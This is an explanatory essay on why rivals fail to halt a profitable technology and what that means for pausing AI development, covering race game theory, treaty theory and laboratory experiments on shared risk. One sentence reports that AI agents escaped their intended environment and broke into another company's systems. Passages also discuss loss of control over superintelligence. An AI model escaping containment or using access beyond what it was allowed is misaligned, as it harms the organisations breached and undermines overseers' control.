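# Coordination failures in halting a profitable technology: historical cases and the prospects for pausing AI development

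## What it means to hold back a technology

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that someone had a strong incentive to pursue. Governments, companies and scientists have occasionally shown such restraint. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons ("death dust") and how states abandoned most of the roughly thirty nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered.

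Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same question. In September 2026 the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, together with Elon Musk, asked the industry to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea two days later. A company or country that stops alone gives up money or power without removing the danger, because its rivals carry on. The result can be a coordination failure, in which all of them go ahead with something that most of them would rather see stopped.

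### What makes a technology tempting

Profit is the most obvious incentive to keep developing a technology. In September 2026, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

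Military advantage works differently because its value depends on what the other side has. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits distrusts most claims that AI is unstoppable, and points out that the people who make them often earn their living from its adoption. But in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), he grants that one version is strong, namely that if China and Russia are building autonomous weapons, the United States can't let itself fall behind. Prestige matters too. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

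Unlike these gains, most of the harms are externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. Suppose a firm expects to earn $1 billion from a product that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the world as a whole is better off without the product. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns, say $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.2 billion. The firm goes ahead because it expects to earn more than it loses.

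A large enough catastrophe would also harm the technology's makers, but whoever decides whether to continue would bear only a small share of the total loss, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would not count any of it. Externalities can also be good. A cure that researchers find with AI helps patients who never paid the AI's developer. A company may therefore harm strangers by stopping as well as by continuing.

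The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but left it alone because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor. This definition excludes many abandoned inventions. According to Maas, the United States chose not to pursue cruise missiles with nuclear ramjet engines because of concerns over risk and treaty commitments, which is some evidence that a government can refuse a weapon because it is dangerous. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. That decision shows only that funders drop projects that do not seem worth the money. Many cases are mixed, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned because of both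 risk and cost.

### Development or use, alone or together

A technology can be restrained before or after it exists. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, which Maas puts at 670,000 times the Hiroshima explosion, but it was never built. American school districts that banned phones, an example Eisikovits gives, restrained only their use. The phones stayed on sale, and any district could lift its ban the next term. Restraint on development is harder to reverse, but it requires people to give up a technology before they have seen its benefits and harms.

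It also matters how many parties hold back. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes individual from collective restraint. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.) A single developer can slow down without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), when it paused parts of its most advanced development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

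Individual restraint comes in two forms. A developer that is ahead can use its lead to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as the lead lasts. It can also drop out of the race and fall behind, but the remaining developers still pose the danger.

Collective restraint means that several parties slow down because of an agreement between them or because an outside authority makes them. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about this even within one country, where a government can set and enforce rules, and more pessimistic still about restraint between countries, where no comparable authority exists. Enforcing collective restraint also tends to concentrate power over AI, a problem that a single company's caution mostly avoids.

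### Three terms from AI development

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It depends on a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith thinks gives anyone who wants to restrain AI significant leverage. Improvements in algorithms are much harder to monitor, and they allow any compute that escapes control to do more, so a limit on compute alone may become less effective over time.

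Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing better AI systems with little or no human help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the process has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, there will be less time to notice a danger and negotiate a response.

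This process also blurs the line between development and use, because a company can use a model it has never released to help build the next one. Rules on how a lab may use a finished model can therefore affect how fast it develops the successor.

### Ban, moratorium, pause and pacing

A ban forbids an activity and sets no end date. A moratorium stops it for a set time or until stated conditions hold. In the debate over AI, a pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable systems; people can go on using existing ones. Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it.

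People use these words loosely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement against building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), called it a ban, while the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a moratorium. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was neither "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The signatories call for a prohibition until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable (full text in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). By the definitions above, that is a moratorium. But the signatories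 named nobody to judge when the conditions are met, and if nobody can meet them, the moratorium would in practice be a ban.

A pause can start on a chosen date or when a test gives an alarming result. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes the second kind for frontier labs, using evaluations that check a model for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

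Pacing is the vaguest of the four terms because it can mean a slowdown of any size. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan in which the major powers would agree to a "verified slowdown" and spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Anthropic announced a much smaller experiment on November 30, 2026. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the offer with scorn in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

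The methods of holding back a technology also vary. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the compute a company may use for internal research, with a progressive tax below the cap and a separate limit on single training runs. It finds significant downsides to six-month training pauses and moratoria on data centres.

### Three positions on AI

Some people want to halt the most advanced development until its makers can show that it is safe. They do not necessarily oppose AI in general. The Future of Life Institute, for example, wants work to continue on controllable tools for health, energy and education. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot (a visible accident or near miss that reveals a danger before a catastrophe). Häggström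 compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 helps little and the driver needs to stop.

Others in this camp worry less than their critics about stopping for too long. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of over-regulation are tiny compared with those of under-regulation, and that a society that wants what AI offers is unlikely to forget to resume development.

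A second group wants to slow AI progress without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his view, the world needs time for safety work to catch up. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that even an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly expects progress to remain rapid but wants it "slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

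People who favour halting AI development and people who favour pacing it disagree partly about how much time safety needs. The forecaster Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing regardless, Lifland would switch from a pause to pacing, resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

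The third position is not to slow AI at all. Its holders argue that a slowdown would give up gains and that a rival would not join it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* that a safety "mindset" in Washington could imperil trillions of dollars in near-term investment and tens of trillions in long-term gains. Stanciuc reported Trump's view that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump regards leadership in AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismiss the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving.

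A person can oppose a slowdown and still support safeguards. The accord that Trump reached with six technology companies in September 2026 calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu notes that it leaves the companies to police themselves, though it mentions the possibility of later laws.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether restraint is possible. Game theory is a way to work out what parties would do if they had certain aims and beliefs. It can show that two rivals who both fear a catastrophe need not race, but not whether the leaders of real countries have that fear. Carlsmith warns that a player who thinks the risk isn't real may rush ahead whatever the others do. In laboratory experiments, researchers can change one feature of a shared danger and watch whether actual people keep cooperating, though the volunteers are risking small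 sums and not an industry or a war.

Historical cases involve real stakes, and a single good one is enough to prove that restraint can happen. A set of cases can also suggest which conditions go with restraint. It is much harder to say how often restraint happens. Maas argues that people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they did not, so a count of known cases may well be too low. Motives are also uncertain, because when a state gives up a promising technology over its risks, later observers may conclude that the technology would never have worked.

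Protest movements and animal advocacy provide narrower evidence, about what outsiders can force a profitable industry to do. Meat production is not a race between great powers, so we can learn more from these cases about companies and voters than about treaties. The attempts to slow AI since 2023 are the most direct evidence, but they are recent and unfinished. Much of the record so far consists of promises by companies and governments, which are weaker evidence than what they actually give up for the sake of restraint.

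## What game theory says about races and agreements to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms that would all rather slow down find it so difficult. An example with two firms and invented numbers explains much of the difficulty.

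### Two firms deciding whether to pause

Two firms are developing the same technology. Each must choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do.

If both firms pause, each earns 50. If only one races, the chance of disaster is 10%. The racing firm wins 100 if there is no disaster, and the other wins nothing. If both race, the chance of disaster rises to 15%, and each firm wins 50 on average if there is none. In a disaster, each firm loses D, even if it paused.

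A firm that races alone therefore expects a payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × D, or 90 − 0.1D, while its paused rival expects −0.1D. When both race, each expects 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × D, or 42.5 − 0.15D.

If a firm knows that its rival will pause, it earns 50 by pausing and 90 − 0.1D by racing, so racing is better if D is below 400. If it knows that its rival will race, it earns −0.1D by pausing and 42.5 − 0.15D by racing, so racing is better if D is below 850. A firm therefore does best to race whatever its rival does when D is below 400, to match its rival when D is between 400 and 850, and to pause whatever its rival does when D is above 850.

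| D | Rival pauses: pause / race | Rival races: pause / race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 / 70 | −20 / 12.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 600 | 50 / 30 | −60 / −47.5 | Stag hunt |
| 1,000 | 50 / −10 | −100 / −107.5 | Pausing is always best |

Both firms do better if both pause than if both race, whatever D is. But when D is below 400, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause is worth little because each firm gains by breaking it. A fine for racing can change this. When D is 200, a fine above 20 removes the gain from breaking a joint pause, and a fine above 32.5 makes pausing the better choice even if the other firm races.

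When D is between 400 and 850, the firms are in a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each firm wants to match the other's choice, so both pausing and both racing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone. To pause, each firm needs confidence that the other will too, but it needs less as the disaster gets worse. With D at 450, a firm should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to pause. With D at 600 the figure is about 38%, and at 800 it is 6%.

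The firms may also disagree about the risks. If D stays at 600 and one firm thinks the true risks are half as large, 5% and 7.5%, it expects 65 from racing alone and does better by racing whatever its rival does. A firm that thinks the risks are twice as large, 20% and 30%, does better by pausing whatever its rival does. So a disagreement about a technology's danger is also a disagreement about which game is being played. One optimistic firm can be enough to start a race, because a firm that accepts the original estimates will also race once it expects its rival to.

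### Is a race to superintelligence a trust problem?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be closer to a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, than to a prisoner's dilemma. People who think an AI race is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind.

One argument against racing to build superintelligence rests on two premises that advocates of racing also need: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and care most about survival. If so, a rival that saw the project nearing success would have reason to attack it. A state that lost control of a system stronger than any army might not survive. If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy. A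 state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other side to do so.

In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. The US therefore builds, because it doesn't trust China enough to hold back. Katzke and Futerman propose verification to address this. Verification need not be perfect, because the more a state prefers joint restraint to a race, the less confident it needs to be that its rival is holding back.

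The argument applies only where its premises hold. If AI brings large but gradual gains that other countries can match, there may be no decisive advantage to race for, and the dangers attributed to that advantage would shrink too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, takes the same side and quotes two opponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement would be extremely unstable because a state could break out and gain a decisive lead. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide, because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. In Ash's view, a state could justify holding back only if it put the chance of doom well above 50%.

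According to the essay, the threshold depends on how bad doom is relative to winning. If winning is worth W, doom costs nine times W and a joint pause is worth zero, a lone racer loses on average once the chance of doom passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%. Ash's 50% threshold is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

That is a good reply to Ash's number, but it doesn't answer his worry that a rival might build in secret. Just above the threshold, a state still needs to be almost certain that the other side has stopped. In the essay's model, when doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 15% chance of happening, a state should pause only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will too. A commenter on the essay objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning far more than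 the essay allows, because winning could decide whether that leader lives or dies.

### Models of rival states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, finds that either side of this argument could be right. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c. If only one accelerates, the steady country still has a probability x, less than one half, of finishing first.

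Accelerating against a steady rival therefore gains a country an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, but joint restraint is also stable if it is less. With A at 100, B at zero and x at 0.3, the gain is 20, so joint restraint is stable if c is above 20.

In this model, a country will not hold back while its rival accelerates, however great the harm. One accelerating country is enough to cause the full harm to both, so the second adds no danger by joining in. In the two-firm example, the second racer raises the risk from 10% to 15%, so pausing can become the best choice whatever the other firm does. The case for pausing therefore depends heavily on whether a second racer adds risk, which neither the paper nor the example can settle.

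Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each period until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier in this version if steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one period. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study of the US and China, adds risks that build up over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

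*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that each choose between a moratorium and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Two of the paper's seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race where capability largely decides who wins, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times that value, both pause. Between the thresholds, whether they pause depends on whether each trusts the other to do the same. A smaller prize for winning lowers both thresholds.

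When the states are unequal, a fourth outcome is possible, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader can pause because it will probably win anyway, but the state behind sees the pause as its best chance to catch up, so it races. A treaty that two equal states would keep may therefore fail when one is far ahead.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments' perception of the danger is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, AI safety summits and new safety institutes. These are fairly weak evidence for their conclusion, because a government gives up very little by taking part in a summit compared with abandoning a race it thinks it can win.

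### How competition erodes caution

Developers in a race also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If its safety level is 0.7, for example, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

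Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team then chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero where that would be negative. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ is the top of the range from which capabilities are drawn. A low μ means that cutting corners matters more than skill. With μ at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks:

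| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams make a race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by cutting its own safety. Enmity between teams also adds to the danger because losing hurts more. Surprisingly, information about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. A leading team that can see a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing about its rivals' progress has no particular reason to do so.

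Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

In a newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises existential risk, which supports the general worry about having more competitors. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off on average.

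### What rivals can see

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. When they can respond, information may help. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop their technology until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Further development risks disaster, but using existing technology does not. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed the same. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

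If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. If a firm suspects strongly enough that its rival is a type that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection can do harm for a while, because each firm is then tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also studied slowing down instead of stopping, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow as the gap widens. The results resemble those of the two-firm example. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium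 and all-out racing is not.

In the intermediate range, a firm cannot bring about pacing just by slowing down. In one numerical case, a firm with a slight lead earns about 1.5% less if it slows down while its rival keeps racing than if it races too, which is enough to make it race.

If safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader in this model races forever, even at high risk. The AI it has already built would remain dangerous during a pause, and the leader would give up too much growth waiting for safety to catch up. This is a reason to start pacing early, if existing systems carry as much of the danger as the model assumes.

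Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can hide their newest systems until they release them. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can then build a lead before anyone notices, and at intermediate risk a long enough delay makes the agreement unworkable. They suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. (Methods of checking an AI agreement between countries come later.)

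### When one dissenter is enough

The actors discussed so far have been self-interested. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that restraint can fail even among people who all want what is best for everyone. Suppose that ten actors could each release a technology that would do more harm than good, and that a single release is enough to cause the harm. Each studies the question honestly and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release is worthwhile. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead.

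Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse. When an arrangement needs everyone's consent, one party's mistake can block a good one. If ten countries must all ratify a good treaty and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing.

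Their remedy is for each actor to become more reluctant to act alone. Actors can share their reasons or defer to the group. Those who can't consult the others can still consider what being the only one in favour would suggest about their own judgment. In one of their examples with two actors, each should go ahead only if the apparent benefit is at least 0.54 times the typical error in such estimates. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

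*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that the curse affects people who fail to allow for their own fallibility, and is not a flaw in collective action as such. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to using the idea to keep others from acting, and considers acting alone mostly good.

The 40% figure also assumes that the ten actors make independent mistakes. AI developers' mistakes may not be independent, because they read much of the same research and hire from the same pool of people. If the actors always erred together, the chance that at least one would err would be only 5%, but no cautious majority would be left to object when it happened. Profit raises the chance of error, since it gives every developer a reason to find the risk acceptable.

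### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the danger that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement among rivals can remove the contest, but it does not by itself make them count the harm to outsiders. That normally takes a law or a liability rule.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the public often fails to get laws that would benefit it. Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $2 billion each and save 300 million people $50 each. The public would gain $15 billion and the firms would lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each firm stands to lose $2 billion and will pay for lobbyists. Hardly anyone will spend weeks campaigning to save $50, especially as they would get the $50 whether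 or not they helped.

A possible catastrophe raises the stakes for each person well above $50, but one person's effort still makes almost no difference to the outcome. Olson thought large groups usually organise only if they can compel people to contribute or offer members something that outsiders don't get, as a union might offer insurance. His theory doesn't easily explain the many people who campaign out of conviction.

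Small groups can cooperate more easily than large ones, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and notices when another stops contributing. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so the features that help them lobby against a rule could also help them keep an agreement among themselves.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Countries have no government above them to punish a broken promise. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore studied treaties that would hold together without outside enforcement, because no member would gain by quitting and no outsider would gain by joining.

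Barrett found that large coalitions tend to form when they matter least. A simple version of the theory shows why. Suppose 100 countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut gives every country a benefit of 4. A treaty is worthwhile with three members, since each gains 12 and pays 10. If one quits, the other two would gain only 8 each for a cost of 10, so they would stop cutting too. The quitter would then lose its net gain of 2, which gives all three a reason to stay. A fourth member could quit, because the other three would keep cutting without it. The treaty therefore stays at three countries, although full cooperation would leave every country 390 better off than if none made cuts.

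If each cut brings every country only 0.11, it takes 91 members to make cutting worthwhile, so a treaty of 91 countries can hold. But full cooperation would leave each country just 1 better off than no cooperation. When cooperation is very valuable, the remaining members will not give it up to punish a quitter, and every country knows this.

Barrett's solution is to design a treaty that changes the incentives. The ozone treaty did this partly by restricting trade with countries that didn't join. Countries can also agree that a treaty will take effect only once enough of them have joined.

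An AI pause may be easier to sustain than pollution cuts, because a country that quits the pause may bring disaster on itself, while one that quits a pollution treaty still enjoys the cleaner air that others provide. The more a country fears the AI disaster, the less it wants to quit. In the two-firm example, higher stakes make an agreement easier to keep. If governments regard the danger as small, though, Barrett's problem returns in a worse form, because a pause by 99 countries may achieve little if the hundredth can build the dangerous system alone.

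### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk figure on surveys in which experts disagree widely, and the value of D in the two-firm example is invented.

Most of these models also have just two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to AGI, treats the two as identical and fixes the rate at which they learn to make AI safe. It acknowledges that it leaves out private companies and smaller states, which may also take part, and the players' ability to choose how much to invest in safety. The second omission matters because the value of a pause depends largely on what people do with the time.

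A country is not a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party also has to win elections, which can reward decisions that harm the country later. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but the politicians and executives who would negotiate a real agreement disagree about them.

In several models, the race ends when someone wins. In reality, the loser might still build its own system, possibly a less safe one. Or it might copy the winner's work cheaply, which would make coming second less bad and racing less attractive. When a game has two equilibria, the mathematics alone often doesn't determine which one people will reach, because that depends on what they expect of each other.

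## What laboratory experiments show about groups facing a shared danger

Researchers can put people in a situation where cooperation and failure are both stable outcomes and watch which one they reach. In the experiments described here, volunteers played for real money, usually €40 or less each. The researchers assigned different rules to groups mostly at random, so a large difference in results probably came from the rules rather than the people.

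### Reaching a joint target

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment modelled on climate negotiations. Six students each started with €40, and in each of ten rounds a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the experiment.

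In an experiment where group members had to contribute enough money to reach a shared target or risk losing what they had left, most groups missed the target. When the risk of loss was 90%, only about half the groups reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018). At a 50% risk, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10%, none did.

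The failures at 10% risk made sense, because a player who gave a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded, while a player in a group where nobody gave anything kept €36 on average. That average fell to €20 at 50% risk and €4 at 90%. At 90%, the players were in a stag hunt. Each was better off paying €20 if that carried the group to the target, but would waste the money if the others gave too little. Half the groups still failed at 90% risk, even though all the players knew the odds.

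Communication can help groups avoid a shared loss. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a version of the experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players give the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing, which left the second group richer. Once all six could choose freely, the richer players still gave much less than the poorer ones. But when players could announce how much they planned to give, groups avoided the loss far more often, even though the pledges weren't binding. The rich used their pledges to signal that they would make up the difference, and the poor believed them.

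Communication has less effect on people who never meant to contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports another experiment, in which messages helped willing players keep contributing when their group fell behind but did not change the behavior of the real free riders.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. The economist Scott Barrett, whose theory of treaties was discussed earlier, and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know the amount. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before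 buying, the players made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of an amount.

Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. In both groups that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20.

Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. A spinning wheel set the exact number after they had bought their chips. These groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, about half as many as the groups that knew the threshold, and all 20 suffered the loss.

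The prices explain the collapse. When players know that 150 chips are enough, whoever buys the last one pays at most €1 and saves €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The buyer also receives €0.05 for each chip, so a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

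Players also kept their promises less often when the threshold was uncertain. When it was known, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, about four in five bought fewer, although they had proposed higher group targets. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded from questionnaire answers that players made ambitious proposals to get others to contribute.

Better information about the threshold helps only if it is quite precise. Barrett and Dannenberg later repeated the game with narrower ranges. Hurlstone and colleagues ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Groups that missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups began with a range of $0 to $240, which a warning narrowed halfway through the game.

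| Game | Threshold known | Narrow range | Wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten players, one round (chips) | 80% succeeded | 40% (145–155) | 0% (140–160 or wider) |
| Six players, ten rounds (dollars) | 90% succeeded | 70% (108–132) | 40% (84–156), 30% (0–240) |

A group succeeded in the ten-round game if it gave at least $120, which was the known threshold and the midpoint of each range. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions, but with only ten groups in each version, the rise in success from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received this warning gave the $132 needed to guarantee safety, or $22 per player.

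Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be to cause a catastrophe. If AI developers behave like the players in these experiments, a warning shot that shows only that the danger is real may do less to restrain them than a measurement of how close it is. Governments could also agree on a limit of their own, such as a cap on compute. But exceeding the limit would not by itself cause a disaster, so the limit would deter developers only if someone enforced it.

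### Protecting people who come later

In the games described so far, players who gave too little risked their own money. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game in which taking too much harmed only other people. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance of another.

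Sixty-eight percent of the players took no more than their fair share of ten units. Yet only four of the 18 pools survived to the second group, and none were left by the fourth.

A group usually fails if even one member takes too much. If each of five players independently has a 68% chance of showing restraint, the chance that all five will is about 15% (0.68 to the fifth power). This is like the unilateralist's curse, except that the players who did the damage were selfish rather than mistaken.

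In another version, the five players voted on how much each would take, and the median vote bound them all. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. A selfish minority could no longer exhaust the pool, and the share of players who chose restraint also rose, to 88%. Hauser and colleagues think some people will hold back only if they know others must too. Voting worked less well when players had to take less to preserve the pool. For every ten units the researchers cut from the total that players could safely take, a pool's chance of surviving fell by about 15 percentage points.

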